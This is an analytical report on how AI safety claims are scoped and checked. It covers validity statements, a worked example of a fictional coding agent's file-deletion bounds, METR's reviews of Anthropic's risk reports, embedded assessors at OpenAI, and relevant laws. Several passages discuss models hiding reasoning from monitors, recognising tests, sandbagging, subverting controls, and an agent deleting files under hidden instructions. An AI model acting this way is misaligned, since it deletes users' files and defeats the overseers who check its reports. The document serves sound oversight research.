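Authors can meet a requirement to discuss limitations without telling the reader much. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices. Nine papers discussed limitations substantively and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Unlike a discussion of limitations, independent verification requires another team to try to prove the authors wrong. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with only ten papers, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 27.8%, which is still far below the nine in ten that discussed limitations.

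Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research, covering transparency, full reporting, claims in proportion to the evidence, independent verification, care of data and code, red-teaming, uncertainty and relevance to decisions. The last two are closest to a validity statement. Under them, researchers would keep a structured record of their assumptions and possible failures, and explain what a result does and does not imply, when others can rely on it and what should trigger an update.

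Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle, and a second person scored three of them as a check. The papers fell into four research areas, and every area averaged 0 for full reporting, 0 for uncertainty and 1 for relevance to decisions. Navaie describes independent verification as near zero in every area, but its average was 1 in two areas and 0.75 in a third. The clearest gaps in these papers are therefore in reporting fully and recording uncertainties.

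If conferences or regulators required such records, authors might learn to write ones with little substance. Navaie's remedies include random checks of the published materials, a lottery that selects important claims for independent verification, and a public place to report errors. Reviewers would treat a record that lists no possible failures as a warning sign. Navaie concedes that well-funded organisations could still produce convincing but empty documents.

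Readers can detect much boilerplate by replacing the model's name with another and checking whether the statement is still true. "Performance may vary in practice" is true of any model, while "We did not test runs longer than two hours" may be false for another model. Simons and colleagues do recommend one stock sentence, in which researchers say they have no reason to believe the results depend on anything they haven't listed. This sentence is useful because it follows a specific list and makes it harder to add convenient conditions later.

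### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

Engineers can state a conditional claim compactly as an assume-guarantee contract, in which a component guarantees a certain result if certain assumptions hold. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies these contracts to agents that use language models and attaches a probability to each guarantee. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18. One software layer checks the robot's plan against the instructions and rules, a second checks whether the surroundings are within the operational design domain, and a third controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. When Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, the second layer blocks that visit. It allows the robot through a dim corridor but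 limits its speed.

If the three guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that all three hold is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2. For example, if each guarantee holds with 99% probability, all three hold with at least 97% probability, even if one failure makes another more likely. When the developer replaces the language model, the structure of the contract can stay the same, but the probabilities need new evidence. Bensalem and colleagues don't yet have a reliable way to estimate these probabilities for an agent, partly because each step the agent takes depends on earlier ones.

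In an ordinary contract, even a slight breach of an assumption voids the guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer guarantees that weaken in proportion to the breach. That requires a measure of how far the system has departed from the assumption, which is available for speeds and distances but not for the meaning of a plan.

For now, the contract is most useful as a way of writing a claim. Like the constrained claims in safety cases, it states conditions, but it also specifies which component or person must meet each one. However, a developer could assign all the difficult conditions to its customers. If a contract assumes that "the user carefully reviews every change", almost any coding agent can be claimed to be safe. A developer that relies on such an assumption should show that users can meet it and usually do, for example by measuring how many planted errors they catch.

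### A worked statement

Suppose a fictional company sells a coding agent called Heron and advertises, "Heron won't delete your files." A more careful version could look like this:

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | Heron deletes files outside its instructions in fewer than 1 in 2,000 covered tasks, with 95% confidence. |
| Inputs | Coding tasks in English that take up to two hours, in projects containing only the customer's own code. Testers reran a random sample of 12,000 such tasks from November 2026. |
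| Elicitation | Testers ran each task once and did not try to provoke a deletion. The claim does not cover attackers. |
| Model version | Heron 2.3, identified by a hash of its weights and standing instructions. |
| Deployment context | A single agent can edit files and run tests in a copy of the project. It has no access to live databases, and a person approves the final changes. |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2027. |
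| Expiry conditions | The claim lapses early if the company changes the model, its standing instructions or its permissions. It also lapses if covered tasks fall below half of all use, or if staff find 16 or more such deletions in a monthly sample of 20,000 covered tasks. |
| Evidence | The scoring rules are public. An outside reviewer has seen the tasks, which contain customers' private code. |

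The testers saw no unauthorised deletions in the 12,000 tasks, which came from 3,000 projects with four tasks each. Tasks from the same project may succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.2, the sample is equivalent to 12,000/(1 + 3 × 0.2) = 7,500 independent tasks. The testers' checking software caught 80% of the deletions they planted, so the 3/*n* rule gives a bound of 3/(0.8 × 7,500) = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The company should publish both adjustments, especially the correlation, which it has to assume because a test without failures gives no way to measure it.

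The threshold of 16 in the expiry conditions follows from the bound of 1 in 2,000. If Heron made unauthorised deletions at that rate, staff would expect about 10 in a sample of 20,000 tasks. Assuming failures are independent, the chance of finding 16 or more would be below 5%, so finding 16 would be good evidence that the claim had stopped being true. Customers could notice some of the other conditions themselves, such as new permissions, whereas outsiders can estimate only one of the main numerical triggers in Anthropic's scope table.

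If the company made an inability claim, such as that Heron could not find unknown flaws in an operating system, the typical length and language of customers' tasks would hardly matter. In the elicitation entry, the company would have to report the testers' skill, tools, token budget and number of attempts, and whether they had fine-tuned the model.

### The uses left outside

The statement still lacks its most important part, an account of what the developer excluded from the domain. Readers need this because a developer can make almost any claim true by shrinking its domain. In the table below, a task that fits several rows counts only in the first.

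| Known use outside the domain | Share of all tasks | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of more than two hours | 15% | Unauthorised deletions in 3 of 1,000 tests |
| Tasks with access to a live database | 10% | Not tested |
| Projects containing code from strangers | 8% | Hidden instructions caused a deletion in 6 of 200 scenarios, with ten attempts at each |
| Instructions in other languages | 5% | Not tested |
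| Several agents working together | 2% | Not tested |

These excluded uses make up 40% of Heron's work. If Heron handles 10,000 tasks a day, 6,000 are covered, and the bound allows up to three of those to involve unauthorised deletions. The 1,500 long runs would add four or five more at the tested rate of 0.3%. Customers could therefore lose files more often in long runs alone than in all the covered uses combined. Without the list of exclusions, "fewer than 1 in 2,000" would badly mislead readers, even though it is accurate for the covered uses.

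If the company narrows the domain after seeing its results, it needs a fresh sample from the narrower domain to calculate the bound. Suppose it had tested every kind of task, found deletions only in the long runs and then removed those runs from the results. The remaining score would be perfect because the company had removed every failure, some of which might have been due to chance. If the company used that score, it would be doing much the same as the psychologists who state their conditions only after a failed replication.

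The list can include only uses the company knows about, but the company can find many of these in its own records and advertising. It may still hesitate to publish them, because Heron could look worse than a competitor whose maker publishes no such list. Simons and colleagues noticed the same incentive in psychology, where broad claims are easier to publish, and wanted journals to require statements from everyone. Navaie suggests that conferences, funders and regulators could require them for AI safety research, and that buyers could favour products whose developers comply.

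Narrow wording could also help the company avoid blame. If a customer loses files in a three-hour run, the company might point to the two-hour limit. That defence is reasonable if the company warned customers clearly and did not encourage long runs, but much weaker if it advertised Heron for overnight work. The rule against promoting drugs for unapproved uses is therefore a useful model.

Even without such advertising, the company knows that 15% of tasks are long runs and that some of these runs end in deletions. It could easily make Heron stop after two hours and ask the user whether to continue. Khlaaf's definition of safety supports expecting the company to do this, since it covers harm to people, property and the environment, including when the system works as specified. Customers can learn from a validity statement what the evidence covers, but the company is still responsible for harm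 it could foresee and prevent.

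## Who would check the stated bounds

Only someone with access to the records of Heron's maker could confirm that the 12,000 test tasks were a random sample, or that staff really inspect 20,000 tasks a month. The people who might check a validity statement have very different access:

| Checker | Access | What they can check | What they usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a paid account | The released model, with its safeguards | Behaviour on inputs they choose, with modest elicitation | The exact version and the developer's test inputs |
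| Conference reviewers | A paper and the materials submitted with it | Whether the authors state each condition and keep their conclusions within it | Whether the authors ran the tests as described |
| Outside evaluators | A model before release, ideally with safeguards off and its raw reasoning visible | Inputs and elicitation, for the version they receive | How staff use and monitor the model inside the company |
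| Embedded assessors | Checkpoints, training records, monitoring logs and some staff | All five conditions, within an agreed scope | Anything outside the scope or after they leave |
| Internal reviewers | Potentially everything | All five conditions | Little in principle, but they work for the developer |
| Governments | Whatever a law or agreement gives them | Potentially all five conditions | Whatever the developer may withhold |

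Someone with a paid account needs only one failure within the stated domain to refute a claim that a model never does something. Confirming a low failure rate takes much more work. To support Heron's bound of 1 in 2,000, a customer would need about 6,000 independent tasks without a failure, and the company could change the model halfway through. Moshood and colleagues took safety claims from two system cards and found that prompts could test only about half of them.

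Outside evaluators can get closer to the developer's own tests. OpenAI describes inviting outside teams to test a particular ability, such as long autonomous tasks or planning laboratory work, with their own methods. These teams also need the right version of the model. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

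Even an evaluator with the final version of a model cannot check some claims. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. An evaluator who receives only the model cannot test those procedures.

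Internal reviewers can see the procedures, but they still have to know where to look. Anthropic's staff had the access to discover that its biology filters were not running on its human feedback platforms, yet the gap lasted eleven months.

### METR and the word "complex"

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is an early example of an outside team checking a claim's scope with access to confidential evidence. METR started the review on 20 August 2025 and published it on 28 October. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, and believed this would also hold for other models within the report's scope. METR relied on information that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report when it agreed that Opus 4.1 was within that scope.

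METR mainly criticised Anthropic for not stating the limit of its claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning "when taking on complex tasks". Anthropic gave only a few examples of what counted as complex. METR thought that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a bad goal, might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning could teach it to do either. If so, Anthropic's evidence about complex tasks would do little to show whether the model had behaved well in its alignment tests because it recognised them.

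METR suggested stating the length of the tasks a claim covers. Outsiders could check length more easily than "complexity", although even a short task may require a lot of hidden reasoning.

METR also questioned how much elicitation supported another claim, that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. METR thought a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts, could plausibly make the model reliable on hour-long software tasks. It considered this a minor issue because the scaffold would be impractical and the resulting ability would probably still be far too weak for serious sabotage.

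### The assurance checklist

Early in the review, METR gave Anthropic a list of ten assumptions and asked it to say whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation. They fall into four groups:

- **Elicitation:** METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside Anthropic, and no ability depended on tools or settings that METR lacked.
- **The model:** Anthropic had not trained it in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. It had no surprising features, such as a memory shared between many copies, and did not do unusually large amounts of hidden computation between visible tokens.
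- **Its reasoning:** METR could see the raw text, and Anthropic knew of no reason why that text would look misleadingly clear or innocent.
- **The tests:** Nobody had seen the model sandbag at any point in training, there was no known reason to think the results were especially misleading, and Anthropic had not withheld anything essential.

A checklist like this takes little effort and covers facts that outside testing would not reveal. But many of the answers concern what the developer knows, so a company that had never looked for a problem could honestly confirm that it knew of none.

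METR therefore asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, and sought to interview employees who had not yet seen them. It had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account did not substantially conflict with the checklist, but one interview is a small sample for a company with many teams.

The most useful discovery came from a follow-up question about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the original draft could not have caught the error. Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain confidential.

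An earlier version of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 are new, so more than 11 of the original issues are no longer listed. But METR had to take Anthropic's estimates of the growth in effective compute between models largely on trust.

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 claim about automated research was harder to support because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it met the threshold.

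METR gave several reasons why the survey of 16 employees was inadequate support for a claim of very low risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 could have chosen it while thinking there was a 40% chance that the model would reach the threshold. The survey also introduced the key question with a request for abilities that "we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged low estimates. METR was also sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work, because of its earlier experiments on software developers.

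Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The accurate result was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one of the five never directly answered the question.

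METR also objected to drawing the conclusion from the survey. A model that cannot replace researchers entirely might still write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction, which could speed up AI progress dramatically. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early warning for automation in every other field, without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

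Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. METR wrote an updated review to reflect the expected changes, removing one minor issue and one significant one, the miscounted answer. The correction made the description of the survey accurate but did not improve the survey itself. METR published both reviews and recommended that readers use the original, which covers the report as Anthropic first released it.

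METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR had used similar evidence in its March review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, where it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents.

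This evidence is reasonable, but it became available only after the release, so it could not have justified the claim when Anthropic made it. Such evidence won't be available when the next model is released either, so a developer making the same claim about that model needs better evidence from before the release. METR recommended larger, more neutral surveys that let people give any percentage, along with measures such as spending on the inputs to AI research.

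### Time and labour

The outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case gives an idea of how much work a review takes when the developer is less involved. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six people each worked about one day a week for three months. That is roughly 78 working days, or nearly four months of full-time work for one person. The reviewers spent part of that time reconstructing information that the developer could have supplied.

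The team members first read the case separately and listed their concerns, so that they would not all follow whoever objected first. Later, two of them each examined one branch of the argument and then criticised each other's work. Others looked for ways the model could cause harm and built arguments against Google DeepMind's conclusion. Two members used a formal method to weigh the evidence. They found the exercise instructive, but its outputs were not directly useful.

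Four person-months of work costs little compared with developing a frontier model. The bigger obstacle is how long the review takes. Google DeepMind's case was meant to cover immediate successors for four months, so a three-month review that began on publication day would leave only one month to use its findings. The same six people working full time could in theory finish in 13 working days, although some steps depend on earlier ones.

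METR's reviews have also lagged behind new models. METR began its official review of the February section on 6 March and published it in May. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the review does not cover. Reviewers can save time by starting on drafts before publication, as METR did with the pilot report.

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, developers began to let outside assessors work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to Sizov (2026), a news report in Ukrainian, six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, giving them roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on alignment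 risks, and compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its arrangements with four organisations are narrower:

| Assessor | Subject | Access and duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Broad access for six people | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions in set categories |
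| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
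| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Interpretability researchers working with OpenAI's staff | Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI |

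The assessments at OpenAI cover questions that earlier outside tests could hardly address. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind it. These questions span inputs, elicitation, successive versions of the model and part of the deployment context.

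Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Readers can then see the assessment's own domain of validity.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, because some of the worst risks may arise from internal use. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the project, but not to the public.

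### The dispute over OpenAI's access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several researchers thought the November programme fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance.

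OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limited access might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

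A narrow assessment is still useful if its conclusion is equally narrow. METR can learn a great deal about one training run without reading everyone's messages. But a scope agreed in advance is poorly suited to finding problems nobody has thought of. Before Anthropic discovered the missing filters on its feedback platforms, it would have had no obvious reason to ask an assessor to examine them. A casual conversation with an engineer might have revealed the problem sooner.

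Rules about conversations with employees also affect what assessors can publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo cannot publish an employee's statement unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI from mistaken remarks by individual employees but also gives the company some control over evidence that might embarrass it.

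### Redactions, delays and vetoes

In its 2025 review, METR judged Anthropic's redactions small and reasonable. By November 2026, the redactions were much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions, say that they depended on redacted evidence, and describe much of that evidence in general terms.

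Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the risk being assessed. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, and nobody outside the two organisations can now examine it. Readers would have lost less if Anthropic had redacted a single clear measurement that METR could vouch for. A second evaluator with the same access would help more here than a longer description of the redactions.

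Anthropic's control over publication has loosened in other ways. For the reviews published in May 2026, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but did not use it, and it made no redactions. Even an unused veto can mislead the public, because people see only the reviews that weren't vetoed. As a safeguard, METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed if the review never appeared. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic has no veto but can still require redactions in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers those redactions justified.

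*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also allow it to ask for time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers follow the same custom with software flaws, since early publication could help attackers. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that a published safety claim is wrong, because customers may keep relying on the claim in the meantime. A developer could withdraw the claim at once and publish the technical details later.

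### Money and dependence

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide model access and free tokens. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz compares its work for OpenAI to a contractor's, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

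Refusing payment does not make an evaluator fully independent, because access is valuable too. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists, 12 involved a partnership with a developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone could download. An evaluator that lost its special access to a closed model could still test it after release, but could no longer see its training or internal use. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. The stated purpose is to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

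METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence, which is a good sign, but in all four reviews described here it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. These arrangements have therefore not yet been tested in the hardest case, where an evaluator concludes that a profitable model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees.

### What the law requires

Most of these checks are voluntary. Anthropic says it also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Three sets of legal rules go further in some respects.

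California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes this requirement. When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but they can comply by reporting that none did.

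SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its model cannot help build a biological weapon, knowing that the model succeeded with a better scaffold. Leaving that out could well make the statement misleading. If the developer had never tried a better scaffold, the exception might protect it, especially while few companies report their elicitation in full. The ban covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so a false claim that Heron never deletes files would fall under ordinary consumer law.

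New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. That office could check their safety claims if it has enough expert staff.

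The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring a domain of validity. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. In effect, they must claim at least one limit on each model's risk, usually a limit on its abilities. Before they put a model on the market, they must also send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and gives what are in effect expiry conditions, the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

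The code also requires evaluation by qualified outsiders, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer searches for suitable evaluators and finds none. Developers must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined the justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. The reports go to regulators, and the public may receive only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

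None of the three requires a developer to state the inputs, elicitation effort, model version, deployment context and time period for each safety claim it publishes, or to have an outsider confirm them. They also treat internal use unevenly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties in California and the EU, applies to models it has released but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where those models might get around oversight.

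### Watching for expiry after release

An expiry condition is useful only if someone notices when it is met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, the date the report covered, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. A threshold meant to give early warning cannot do so if outsiders learn of a possible crossing that late.

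Embedded assessors could shorten the delay because they can see changes as they happen. They could also check most of the conditions in Anthropic's scope table that outsiders cannot observe. But the current pilots at OpenAI are temporary. Transluce's six-week pilot will end in January 2027, and Apollo's four-month pilot will end in the spring. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Between assessments, only OpenAI's staff can watch most of its internal conditions.

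Outsiders can check other conditions without special access. Customers can report failures and new permissions, and software can detect a changed version if the developer publishes a hash. Journalists and researchers can report new attacks. Regulators could collect these reports and require a developer to explain why its claim still holds. The EU code already allows them to do part of this.

A validity statement should name who monitors each expiry condition, how often they check and how soon they must announce a breach. For Heron, the company's staff would inspect the monthly sample, but they would have a reason to classify doubtful deletions as authorised. An outside assessor could plant unauthorised deletions in the sample and count how many the staff report. If the staff caught only half of them, the company would have to lower its threshold of 16 to account for the deletions the staff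 miss, or withdraw the claim until its checks improved.
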